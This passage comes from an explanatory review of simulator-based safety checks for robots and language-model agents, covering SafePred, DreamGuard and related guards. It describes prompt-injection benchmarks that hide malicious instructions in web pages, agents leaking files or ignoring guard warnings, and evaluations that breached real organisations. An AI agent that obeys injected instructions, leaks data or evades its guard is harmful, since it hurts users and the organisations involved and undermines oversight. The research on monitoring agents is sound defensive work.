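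The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the weights never exceed the cap. Engineers can check this assumption by computing the *retained mass*, which is the average weight after capping. The average is exactly 1 before capping, so a retained mass below 1 shows that the cap has removed some weight. Tangri and Calliess report retained masses of 0.80 for HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 for PointGoal and 0.98 for IcyLake, so the assumption did not hold exactly in any of the three tasks.

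They also prove how much harm the cap could hide. At each step, the hidden cost is at most the lost weight times the largest possible safety cost. We can get a rough idea of the total by treating the retained mass as the same at every step:

| Task | Retained mass | Most cost the cap could hide | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.80 | 20 | 5 |
| PointGoal | 0.92 | 8 | 8 |
| IcyLake | 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

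If the test had added these amounts to its upper bounds, it could have approved no policies in HalfCheetahVelocity and almost none in the other two tasks. These amounts are worst cases, in which all the lost weight falls on steps with the maximum safety cost. The true errors were probably much smaller, since separate measurements of the deployed policies' costs agreed with the guarantee. But the theorem does not strictly cover these experiments, so the evidence that Dejavu was safe in them comes from those measurements.

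Dejavu caps the running product of the ratios, so that ratios above and below 1 can cancel before the cap applies. Capping each ratio separately would be worse, because with a cap of 1 on every ratio, which some other algorithms use, the estimate could never show that the new policy causes more harm than the baseline.

### If engineers know how wrong the simulator is

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, also compare a new policy with a baseline, but they rely on the simulator for the comparison. For every state and action, the engineers must supply a limit on the L1 distance between the simulated and real probabilities of the next state. These limits define a set of plausible worlds, Ξ, that includes reality. The method then looks for a policy π that will

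maximise the lowest value of ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) over all ξ in Ξ,

where ρ is a policy's expected discounted reward in world ξ and π_B is the baseline. The result can't be negative, because choosing the baseline itself gives zero. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline in every plausible world, including the real one.

The formula compares both policies in the same world. Suppose the engineers don't know whether the landing is wet:

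| Floor | Baseline reward | New policy's reward | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Wet | 3 | 5 | 2 |

A common test rejects the new policy because its worst result, 5, is below the baseline's best, 6. The baseline would fail this test against itself. Petrik and colleagues accept the new policy because it beats the baseline by at least 2 on either floor. Their method can also combine the policies, using the new one where the simulator is accurate and keeping the baseline elsewhere.

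Sometimes it is best to choose at random. If one change improves the reward by 1 only in the first of two plausible worlds, and another does so only in the second, neither change alone guarantees an improvement. Choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an average improvement of 1/2 in either world.

Finding the best policy exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem. It becomes manageable if the engineers know exactly what happens when the baseline acts, so Petrik and colleagues suggest treating the simulator as exact for the baseline's actions. That assumption is reasonable when the baseline has already produced plenty of data, but the safety guarantee then depends on the assumption being true.

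If the simulator is worse than the engineers think, Dejavu needs more real data, whereas Petrik and colleagues' method loses its guarantee. However, their method can approve an action the baseline has never taken, provided someone knows how accurately the simulator predicts the action's effects. Dejavu can't approve such an action because it has no real examples of it to weight. Petrik and colleagues also define safety as earning at least as much reward as the baseline, so a catastrophe matters only as far as it lowers the reward.

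### Rare catastrophes

Like SPiDR and SOOPER, Dejavu limits only the expected safety cost. In HalfCheetahVelocity, that limit is 5, but the discounted cost of a single run can reach about 100. A policy could therefore break the speed limit at every step of one run in twenty and still meet the cost limit.

A rare catastrophe is harder to detect. As with a thousand simulated trips, 1,024 real runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if the new policy is identical to the baseline and every weight is 1. Dejavu's test must allow for weights of up to 2.7 and uses cautious stakes, so its upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.6 per cent.

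A direct test needs three million failure-free runs to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. Dejavu's cap and stakes would raise that to at least 16 million. Unlike the bounds based on a simulator's error at each step, these figures don't depend on the simulator, so improving it can't reduce them.

Real data is least useful for ruling out an action that is unacceptable even once. A safe baseline never takes such an action, so its recordings contain no examples. If the new policy might take it, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The theorem excludes these policies by assumption, so engineers must detect them another way. They could use a simulator to reject policies that look catastrophic before testing the rest on real data, since Dejavu can test candidates from any source that doesn't use the current baseline's recordings.

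## Do predicted consequences make language-model agents safer?

Predicted consequences often make language-model agents safer when a prediction of harm blocks the action, but much less reliably when the agent is free to ignore it. These agents are language models that use a browser, a terminal or other software tools, for example to order supplies or repair a program. Physics engines don't cover websites and office files, but a language model was trained on a great deal of text about what happens when somebody clicks "Submit order", so it can act as a simulator by describing the likely result in words.

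### Predicting web pages in words

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this with a system called WebDreamer in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*. Their main aim was to complete more tasks. An ordinary web agent picks whichever action looks best on the current page. A *tree search* tries several paths through the site and goes back when one works poorly, but on a real website the agent may be unable to undo an order or a changed privacy setting. In a test environment, the search can go back by resetting the site and replaying its earlier actions, but the agent can't reset a real shop's website.

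WebDreamer explores the paths in imagination instead:

1. A language model suggests several actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a language model describes how the page would change.
3. A language model scores each description 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if it would have gone wrong. The system averages the scores over several simulations.
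4. The agent takes the action with the highest average, then repeats the process from the page that actually appears.

The simulation can run for several steps, but one step worked best. These are the success rates with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, along with the time per task on one of the test sites:

| Method | Test copies of three sites | Real sites (Online-Mind2Web) | Real sites (Mind2Web-Live) | Time per task, classified ads |
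|---|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% | 68 seconds |
| Tree search | 26.2% | not possible | not possible | 749 seconds |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 184 seconds |

The agent's success depended on the quality of the predictions. With a weaker simulator, Qwen2-VL-72B, its success rate on Mind2Web-Live fell to 18.3 per cent, lower than without look-ahead. With a much smaller simulator that Gu and colleagues trained on 3.1 million web interactions, the rate was 24.0 per cent.

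WebDreamer scores actions only by their progress toward completing the task, so an action that finishes the task and also publishes a customer's address could still score 1. To rule out harmful actions, a system has to compare the predicted result with some standard of harm.

### Checking a forecast against rules

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guard of this kind for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They were concerned about actions that look harmless at first. In one of their examples, an agent upgrades the operating system's own copy of Python to get a project running. The project then works, but other services on the machine break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

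Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety rules. The model predicts the immediate change to the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, such as whether the action creates an obstacle that nobody can undo. It does not simulate the screens in between, because Chen and colleagues consider multi-step predictions unreliable.

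The model then lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise SafePred explains the problem, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action.

The main tests used a GPT-4o agent and a separate model, Qwen3-Max, as the predictor. The WASP benchmark hides malicious instructions in web pages, an attack called *prompt injection*. OS-Harm includes similar attacks as well as harmful mistakes of the agent's own:

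| Guard | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Rules shown to the agent | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard, a check without prediction | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred roughly tripled the average delay, from 78.5 with no guard to 232.6, about the same as HarmonyGuard's. It also used nearly twice as many *tokens*, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes.

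These are large gains, but prediction accounts for only part of them. On WASP, showing the agent the rules alone produced most of the improvement in rule-following. When Chen and colleagues had several guards label recorded actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6 per cent of the time, while two guards without prediction were right 89.4 and 89.5 per cent of the time. SafePred also rejected 4.5 per cent of the safe actions, compared with 2.5 per cent for the better of the other two.

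There is even less evidence on delayed harm. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks. The unguarded agent followed the rules in 93.2 per cent of them, so it broke a rule in only three, and SafePred broke none. The paper reports that SafePred completed 35 per cent of these tasks, which is also its rate for the whole benchmark, but the paper's other figures imply about 25 per cent. The unguarded agent completed 22.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks were mostly designed around immediate violations.

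### A forecast made of numbers

Writing out a prediction before every action is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses numbers instead of words. A language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A much smaller neural network keeps a running summary of events so far and predicts what it will be after the action.

DreamGuard calculates two scores from the predicted summary. The *hazard score* estimates whether this action would cause harm now. The *build-up score* estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. For instance, an agent might leak an internal file through three steps that each look routine: finding the file, moving it to a shared workspace and then creating a public link to it.

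During training, the target for the build-up score is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, and 0.26 three steps before. It is 0 for earlier steps, so the guard learns to warn up to three steps ahead.

DreamGuard blocks the action if the hazard score reaches one threshold, and puts it on hold if a combination of current and recent scores reaches another. The researchers set the hold threshold with a conformal method like the one for database queries. They take the guard's highest score from each of a set of recorded safe runs, then set the threshold so that at most a chosen share of those scores, such as 10 per cent, lies above it. This limits false alarms on similar runs but does not limit missed dangers.

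Lin and colleagues trained the guard and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then tested it on new runs from that benchmark and on three others:

| Benchmark | Dangerous runs that raised an alarm | Safe runs that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

The SafetyDrift figures are consistent with flagging 26 of 27 dangerous runs and 1 of 27 safe ones, so that test was probably small. On AgentDojo the false-alarm rate was about eight times as high, which suggests thresholds set on one kind of task don't carry over well to another. DreamGuard took only about 25 milliseconds per check, though, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

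The prediction step mainly reduced false alarms. When the researchers scored the current summary instead of the predicted one on ASSE-Security, the guard caught almost as many dangerous runs (76.1 per cent), but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 25.4 per cent.

Those tests used recordings, but Lin and colleagues also ran 100 live cases with a GPT-5.1 agent and mock tools. Without a guard, the agent stayed safe in 9 of the 48 dangerous cases and completed 49 of the 52 harmless ones. With DreamGuard, it stayed safe in 35 and completed 47. That is a large improvement, but the agent still acted unsafely in 13 dangerous cases. With TS-Guard, which checks actions without forecasting later states, the agent stayed safe in 32 dangerous cases, three fewer than with DreamGuard, and also completed 47 harmless ones.

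### Optional advice and binding checks

SafePred combines a prediction, an explanation and the power to block an action, so its results don't show which of these makes the agent safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, separated them by running the same agents in three ways:

- With *no prediction*, the agent acts on its own judgement.
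- With *optional prediction*, the agent can ask for a forecast and then decide what to do with it.
- With *binding prediction*, a guard checks proposed actions, blocks those it considers too risky and asks for a replacement.

The predictions followed SafePred's method. The agents worked on office tasks from HarnessAudit, which limits the tools and information they may use, and on simulated household tasks from IS-Bench. By default, the same model served as agent and predictor. The office score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each kind of violation. The household score is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the benchmark confirmed that it did so safely:

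| Agent | Office safety: none | Optional | Binding | Household safe success: none | Optional | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

In the office tasks, the binding check made all four agents safer, a better result than the paper's title suggests. But task completion fell from 85.7 to 77.3 for GLM and from 89.8 to 85.2 for GPT-5.6-Terra, and hardly changed for the other two. In the household tasks, only Gemini had more safe successes with the binding check than with no prediction. The check multiplied token use by 6.3 in the office tasks and 3.2 in the household ones.

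Optional predictions made two of the four agents less safe in the office tasks. The predictions helped so little partly because the agents seldom asked for them, doing so in 25 to 47 per cent of office runs and at most 16 per cent of household runs. In the office tasks, agents usually changed their next action after asking for a prediction, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20 per cent.

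### How accurate were the predictions?

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs. Models with high overall accuracy were often poor at detecting danger. When most actions are safe, a predictor can be right about nearly all actions and still miss many of the dangerous ones.

Several models also detected far fewer risks when predicting beyond the current action. The researchers asked for predictions up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and three in the household tasks. Detection did not decline steadily as the models predicted further ahead. It declined comparatively little for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built specifically to simulate agents' environments, when it predicted the later risk directly. Giving a predictor the full rules for the task could help it detect more risks.

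The test of long-range prediction is hard because the predictor has to predict the agent's future actions as well as their consequences. In an example from the paper, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary and then publishes a version containing personal details. While the agent is still reading the report, whether a leak occurs depends on choices the agent has not yet made. A robot's run-time check avoids this problem by simulating a known fallback policy.

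Failing to predict the leak two steps ahead may not matter if the guard checks again just before publication. It matters more when an early action removes the safe options, such as when the robot speeds towards the stairs or the agent replaces the operating system's copy of Python.

### Do the agents use what they are told?

A guard can also predict a hazard correctly and still allow the action later. In one household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard predicted the hazard, blocked the action and suggested switching the strip off. The agent tried, but the strip had no working switch in the simulation, and the agent then proposed pouring again. The predictor's output still described the strip as live but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guard let the agent pour and the run failed its safety check.

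In other runs, agents took a forecast of zero risk as permission to go ahead. Before submitting a compliance report, one agent asked for a prediction because the filing was irreversible. The predictor predicted no violations and the agent filed the report without checking further, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the predictions mattered in the office tasks by removing the explanation, damaging it or replacing it with irrelevant text. With irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers conclude that a guard can appear to improve safety even when the agent isn't using the content of the guard's predictions, and that accurate predictions help only if the agent uses them in later decisions.

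The guard kept its original verdict on whether each action was risky, so it could still block dangerous actions when the agent received nonsense as the reason. The tampering results therefore count less against prediction than they seem to. The fall in completion suggests that Qwen did use the explanations, mainly to find an acceptable way to finish the task. For Gemini, however, damaged or irrelevant explanations lowered both safety and completion.

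In another condition, the researchers reversed the verdicts as well, so that the guard tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score dropped to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. This is probably because most actions are safe, so a reversed guard stops nearly everything, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. The safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

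### Why do the studies disagree?

In all three studies, guards that could block actions made at least some agents safer. The results differ more on how much safer the agents became and whether they got less done. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SafePred raised task completion. In Lin and colleagues' live test, the agent with SafePred stayed safe in 20 of 48 dangerous cases, up from 9 without a guard, but completed the task in only 35 of 52 harmless cases, down from 49.

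The choice of tasks probably explains much of this. SafePred did best against prompt injection. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction usually breaks a rule and abandons its task, so preventing the mistake improves both scores. One of SafePred's rules also requires every action to serve the user's goal, which helps the agent when it gets stuck in a loop. Household hazards can depend on physical details that a text prediction gets wrong, such as whether a power strip has a switch. Zhao and colleagues used the same four agents in both settings, and the binding check helped all four in one setting but only one in the other.

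Differences in models may contribute too. Chen and colleagues paired an older agent with a separate predictor, while Zhao and colleagues usually had each model check its own actions. A model that overlooks a danger when choosing an action may overlook it again when predicting the outcome. However, in the tests that tried a separate predictor, it helped less than self-checking. Binding checks raised Qwen's office safety by 8.3 points when it checked itself, but by only 2.7 with Gemini as the predictor and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A capable agent may also need a predictor less. For example, one agent without a predictor switched off an electric fan before cleaning it.

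The studies also measured safety differently. Chen and colleagues had a language model judge whether each run as a whole followed the rules. In their recorded tests, Lin and colleagues counted a dangerous run as caught if the guard raised an alarm at any point, even after the first harmful step. In Zhao and colleagues' household tasks, the result can reverse depending on which runs are counted. With binding checks, GPT-5.6-Terra's safe successes fell from 27.5 to 26.0 per cent of all runs, but rose from 29.4 to 31.6 per cent of the runs that the benchmark could judge.

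No study varied the tasks, models and scoring one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

### Trying the action on a copy

A software agent can copy the system and try an action on the copy first, which a robot can't do. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent proposes deleting a large folder called "old_exports". The payroll program reads a file in that folder every Friday, but a language model might predict from the name that only outdated files will disappear.

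A guard could instead copy the server, delete the folder from the copy and run the payroll program there. The program would stop because of the missing file, and the guard would reject the deletion. This works without anyone knowing about the payroll file in advance, as long as the checks include the payroll program. A guard that checks only that the server still starts would miss the danger, as the language model did.

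A copy is more faithful than a prediction because the real software determines the result. But a copy takes time and storage to make and can go out of date. If a colleague saves a new file in the folder after the guard makes the copy, the test won't show that the real deletion would destroy that file. A prediction is also better suited to consequences that no quick test can produce, such as an auditor asking for the files next year.

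Zhao and colleagues tried this in the office tasks. Their guard ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the current state and checked the result against the safety rules. It changed the live environment only if the action passed:

| Agent | Safety with prediction | Safety with a copy | Completion with prediction | Completion with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
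| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

The copy made Gemini much safer but barely changed the safety of the other two, and all three still committed violations. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to agents ignoring what the trial revealed when they make later decisions. For example, an agent might learn that a report contains personal details, remove them before publishing it, and then email the original to a partner. Alternatively, the checks on the copy may not have covered every violation that counted towards the final score. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

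A copy must also be isolated. If "old_exports" is on a shared drive that the copied server is also connected to, the trial will delete the real files. The copy shouldn't have working passwords for other systems or be able to send email or make payments. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that misconfigured evaluations reached three real organisations.

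A trial in an isolated copy can show that deleting the folder breaks the payroll program, but not how a bank or a customer would respond to a message, because the copy can't contact them. To test that, engineers need a stand-in for the bank or customer, and the result is only as reliable as the stand-in.

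## How often does a simulator's verdict match reality?

How well simulators match reality varies widely between studies. A simulator of a self-driving car missed about 17 per cent of the real dangers, and a simulator of a small wheeled robot missed 33 per cent. A simulator of a robot arm showed no danger in cluttered scenes where the real arm broke a safety rule in almost a third of its runs.

To compare studies, we need a separate rate for each kind of error. The *missed-danger rate* is the share of dangerous cases that the simulator passed. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe cases that it rejected.

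### A car and a hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a digital copy of a test site in California. They simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian starts to cross the road, hesitates and walks on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so this threshold left very little room in front.

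The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2 per cent were unsafe. The researchers repeated seven cases at the real site: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were comfortably safe. They ran these cases 23 times in total, using a real car and a dummy on a moving platform as the pedestrian.

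The two cases the simulator predicted would be unsafe produced 8 real runs, of which 5 were unsafe, including a collision with the dummy. The five cases it predicted would be safe produced 15 real runs, of which 1 was unsafe. In that run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulator had predicted 5.85. The simulator therefore missed 1 of 6 dangerous runs and raised a false alarm on 3 of 17 safe ones. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the missed-danger rate runs from below 1 per cent to 64 per cent, even if we treat repeated runs of a case as independent.

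Some of the mismatch came from the test equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Results also varied between runs of the same case. In one case, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. The two cases the simulator rejected were unsafe in 2 of 4 and 3 of 4 real runs. No yes-or-no verdict can be right about every run of such a case, so a predicted probability of danger would be more useful.

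### A robot that leaves its track

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small wheeled robot that uses a neural network and camera images to follow a track marked with tape. The researchers added noise to a few small patches of each image and used a search algorithm to find the patches that disturbed the steering most. They defined danger as leaving the track.

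From 600 such disturbances, they chose 30 that had made the simulated robot leave the track and 30 that had not. They ran each disturbance once on the real robot and compared the result with two simulated runs, which gave 120 comparisons from 60 cases. Here are the results of both studies:

| | Car and pedestrian | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 23 | 120 |
| Missed dangers | 1 of 6 (17%) | 28 of 86 (33%) |
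| False alarms | 3 of 17 (18%) | 3 of 34 (9%) |
| Alarms that were right | 5 of 8 (63%) | 58 of 61 (95%) |
| Passes that were wrong | 1 of 15 (7%) | 28 of 59 (47%) |

The simulator was nearly always right when it predicted that the wheeled robot would leave the track, but right only slightly more than half the time when it predicted that the robot would stay on. Sohail and colleagues conclude that simulation is useful for finding failures but that a simulated pass doesn't prove safety.

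These results may understate the simulator's accuracy. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, so the real robot had less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues attribute the real robot's leaving the track sooner to this difference. It could also explain some of the dangers the simulator missed, in which case simulating the real track would have caught more of them.

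### Why a high correlation can hide danger

Many robotics studies report a single correlation between simulated and real success rates. For example, *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a learned simulator that generates video and reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight robot policies. A correlation of 1 would mean the simulated and real rates lie exactly on a rising straight line.

A high correlation between simulated and real rates helps developers decide which policy is likely to succeed more often, but it doesn't show that the predicted rates are right. Suppose three policies have simulated accident rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent and real rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The correlation is 1, although the simulator underestimates every rate a hundredfold.

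Task success is also a poor measure of safety, because a robot can break something while completing its task. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They ran three policies on a robot arm in cluttered scenes and in scenes where the arm had to open a drawer. Some scenes were familiar, and in others they changed the target object's appearance or position. For each combination of policy and setting, they ran 30 simulated trials and 30 real ones. They counted a trial as unsafe if the arm broke a safety rule for the task, for instance by knocking something over.

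Across the twelve combinations, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for safety violations. The published percentages give these totals:

| Scenes | Unsafe simulated trials | Unsafe real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Clutter, altered | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Drawer, familiar | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Drawer, altered | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

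The simulator gave no warning in the altered clutter scenes, where the real arm was unsafe in more than half its trials. In the familiar drawer scenes, the total numbers of unsafe simulated and real trials were close, but only because errors cancelled out. One policy was unsafe in 12 simulated trials and 21 real ones, while another was unsafe in 9 simulated trials and 4 real ones.

We can't calculate a missed-danger rate from these figures because the researchers didn't pair each simulated trial with a real one. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a human operator judged the real trials while a program judged the simulated ones. These differences may account for part of the gap.

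A low violation rate can also be misleading. Before further training, the policies that Peng and colleagues tested in simulation appeared safe in 78 to 83 per cent of trials, but the arm never touched or moved any of the task's objects in half to four-fifths of those trials. After training, the policies did much more, but they broke a safety rule in 6 to 21 per cent of their successful trials.

Another way to go beyond correlation is to compare the stages at which simulated and real trials fail, as *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) proposes. If a simulated arm never grips a cup and the real arm grips and then drops it, both trials count as failures, but only the real one breaks the cup.

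### Looking for dangers in generated video

The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used a simulator to look for dangers directly. The team adapted Veo, a video-generation model, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show if the robot made a given series of movements. They compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies.

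For ordinary tasks, the team simulated 80 combinations of scene and instruction for eight seconds each. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates were too low but correlated strongly with the real ones. It also predicted fairly well which changes to a scene would hurt performance most. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real results across different kinds of change was 0.86.

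For the safety tests, the team edited hazards into pictures of the robot's workspace. They kept only scenes where the danger depended on how the robot carried out the request, since a filter could reject an obviously harmful request without any simulation. In one scene, the simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

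The simulator can therefore reveal some real dangers without exposing anyone to them. But the team doesn't report how many scenes it tried or how many predicted dangers didn't occur in reality. It also reports no real tests of the hazardous scenes that looked safe in simulation, so we can't calculate the rate of false alarms or missed dangers. The simulator is likely to miss dangers in tasks that involve touching small objects, which the team says is still difficult to simulate. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something else.

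Errors of this kind can also cause false alarms. Conventional physics engines sometimes miscalculate contact and throw an object out of place, so a trial can fail because of the simulator rather than the policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) shows how large this effect can be by counting the affected trials first as all failures and then as all successes. On five tasks, one policy's success rate could be anywhere from 75.8 to 98.5 per cent. To narrow the range, the paper replays the recorded actions with the faulty contact corrected.

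### What a failure costs

A more accurate simulator isn't always worth the extra time. *Leveraging Multiple Environments for Learning and Decision Making* (Suárez-Hernández, Gaugry and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a robot arm that removes the circuit board from a hard drive. The robot has to learn how often each movement works. If its estimate of how a movement turns out in simulation is still uncertain, it spends 20 seconds simulating the movement before trying it for real.

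The robot then combines its simulated and real results. Each simulated attempt counts as

10/√(1 + N)

real attempts, where N is the number of real attempts so far. Suppose a movement works in 15 of 20 simulated attempts. Before any real attempts, the robot estimates a success rate of 75 per cent. After 99 real attempts with 40 successes, each simulated attempt counts as one real attempt, and the estimate is 55/119, or 46 per cent. The simulator matters most at the start, when the robot has little other evidence.

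The researchers compared a high-quality simulator, a low-quality one and no simulator at all. The low-quality simulator described the parts with about a tenth as many points, so it ran faster but sometimes predicted different results. The robot's score rose by 1 for each success and fell by 0, 5 or 10 for each failure, depending on the experiment.

When failures carried no penalty, the robot gained points fastest by skipping simulation, because simulating took time. When the penalty was high, simulating first avoided many early losses. With the penalty of 5, the robot still gained points sooner with the low-quality simulator, or with none, than with the high-quality one. In the long run, all three versions gained points at the same rate, because the robot eventually stopped simulating. Balsa's more accurate cost model also mainly affected how quickly the program learned.

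Suárez-Hernández and colleagues report scores over time, not separate counts of missed dangers and false alarms, and a failed attempt to remove a circuit board isn't catastrophic. But their penalties show how the severity of failure changes how confident a robot needs to be. If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 5, a movement is worth trying only if it succeeds more than five times in six. With a 10-point penalty, it has to succeed more than ten times in eleven.

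### Rare catastrophes and the best threshold

Suppose 100 of a million actions are catastrophic, and a simulator catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the rest. It stops 95 catastrophic actions, misses 5 and rejects 49,995 safe ones, so only about one rejection in 527 is justified. Even so, the simulator makes the agent much safer, because the share of catastrophic actions among those it allows falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 190,000.

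Overall accuracy does not reflect any of this. The simulator is correct on 95 per cent of the actions, but one that approved everything would be correct on 99.99 per cent and miss every catastrophe. Some of the language models that Zhao and colleagues tested as predictors had the same problem.

Like the Blocker in Pong, many simulators can give each action a risk score and reject those above a threshold. The table shows three possible thresholds for the same million actions. The last three columns give the total cost of both kinds of error if a false alarm costs 1 and a missed danger costs 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000:

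| Threshold | Missed dangers | False alarms | Total at 1,000 | Total at 10,000 | Total at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: catches 80%, rejects 1% of safe actions | 20 | 9,999 | 29,999 | 209,999 | 2,009,999 |
| Medium: catches 95%, rejects 5% | 5 | 49,995 | 54,995 | 99,995 | 549,995 |
| Low: catches 99%, rejects 20% | 1 | 199,980 | 200,980 | 209,980 | 299,980 |

Each threshold is best under one of the three assumptions about how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If a false alarm means a short detour and a missed danger means a dented robot, the high threshold may be best. If a missed danger means someone gets hurt, the agent should accept many more detours.

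If the risk score is an accurate probability p, there is a simple rule. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. Rejecting the action costs F if it was safe, and allowing it costs M if it was dangerous, so the agent should reject it when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 10,000, the agent should reject any action with more than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. A 50% threshold would make sense only if both errors were equally bad.

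This rule has the same weakness as deducting points for a fall down the stairs, because it assumes that avoiding enough detours can make up for a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is unacceptable even once, the designer can instead set a limit on the probability of missing a danger and accept however many false alarms that requires. Even a simulator with an independent 99 per cent chance of catching each of the 100 catastrophic actions has a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching all 100, it would need to catch each one with a probability of about 99.99 per cent.

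### When test cases differ from real use

The best threshold also depends on how common danger is. If only 10 of the million actions were catastrophic and each missed danger counted as a loss of 10,000, the high threshold would lead to a smaller total loss than the medium one. Tests often contain far more danger than ordinary use, because engineers want to see failures without waiting for them.

In the wheeled-robot study, 43 of the 60 disturbances made the real robot leave the track, which is one reason 95 per cent of the alarms were right. If only 1 per cent of disturbances were dangerous and the two error rates stayed the same, about 7 per cent of alarms would be right. An operator who saw that many false alarms might start to ignore the alarms.

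Choosing cases for real tests by their simulated verdict also distorts the missed-danger rate. In the car study, about a third of the real runs came from cases that the simulator had rejected, but it had rejected only 2 per cent of all 1,294 cases. If the track results applied to every simulated case, about 16 of the roughly 26 rejected cases would be dangerous in reality, as would about 85 (one in fifteen) of the 1,268 that passed. The simulator would miss 84 per cent of all dangers, compared with 17 per cent in the track runs.

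That figure is probably too high, because 10 of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation came from cases the researchers had picked for being close to unsafe ones. The only dangerous run the simulator missed was among those ten. None of the other five runs, which came from comfortably safe cases, was dangerous, but five runs are too few to show that such cases are rarely dangerous. If 1.3 per cent of the cases the simulator passed as safe were dangerous in reality, it would miss half of all dangerous cases.

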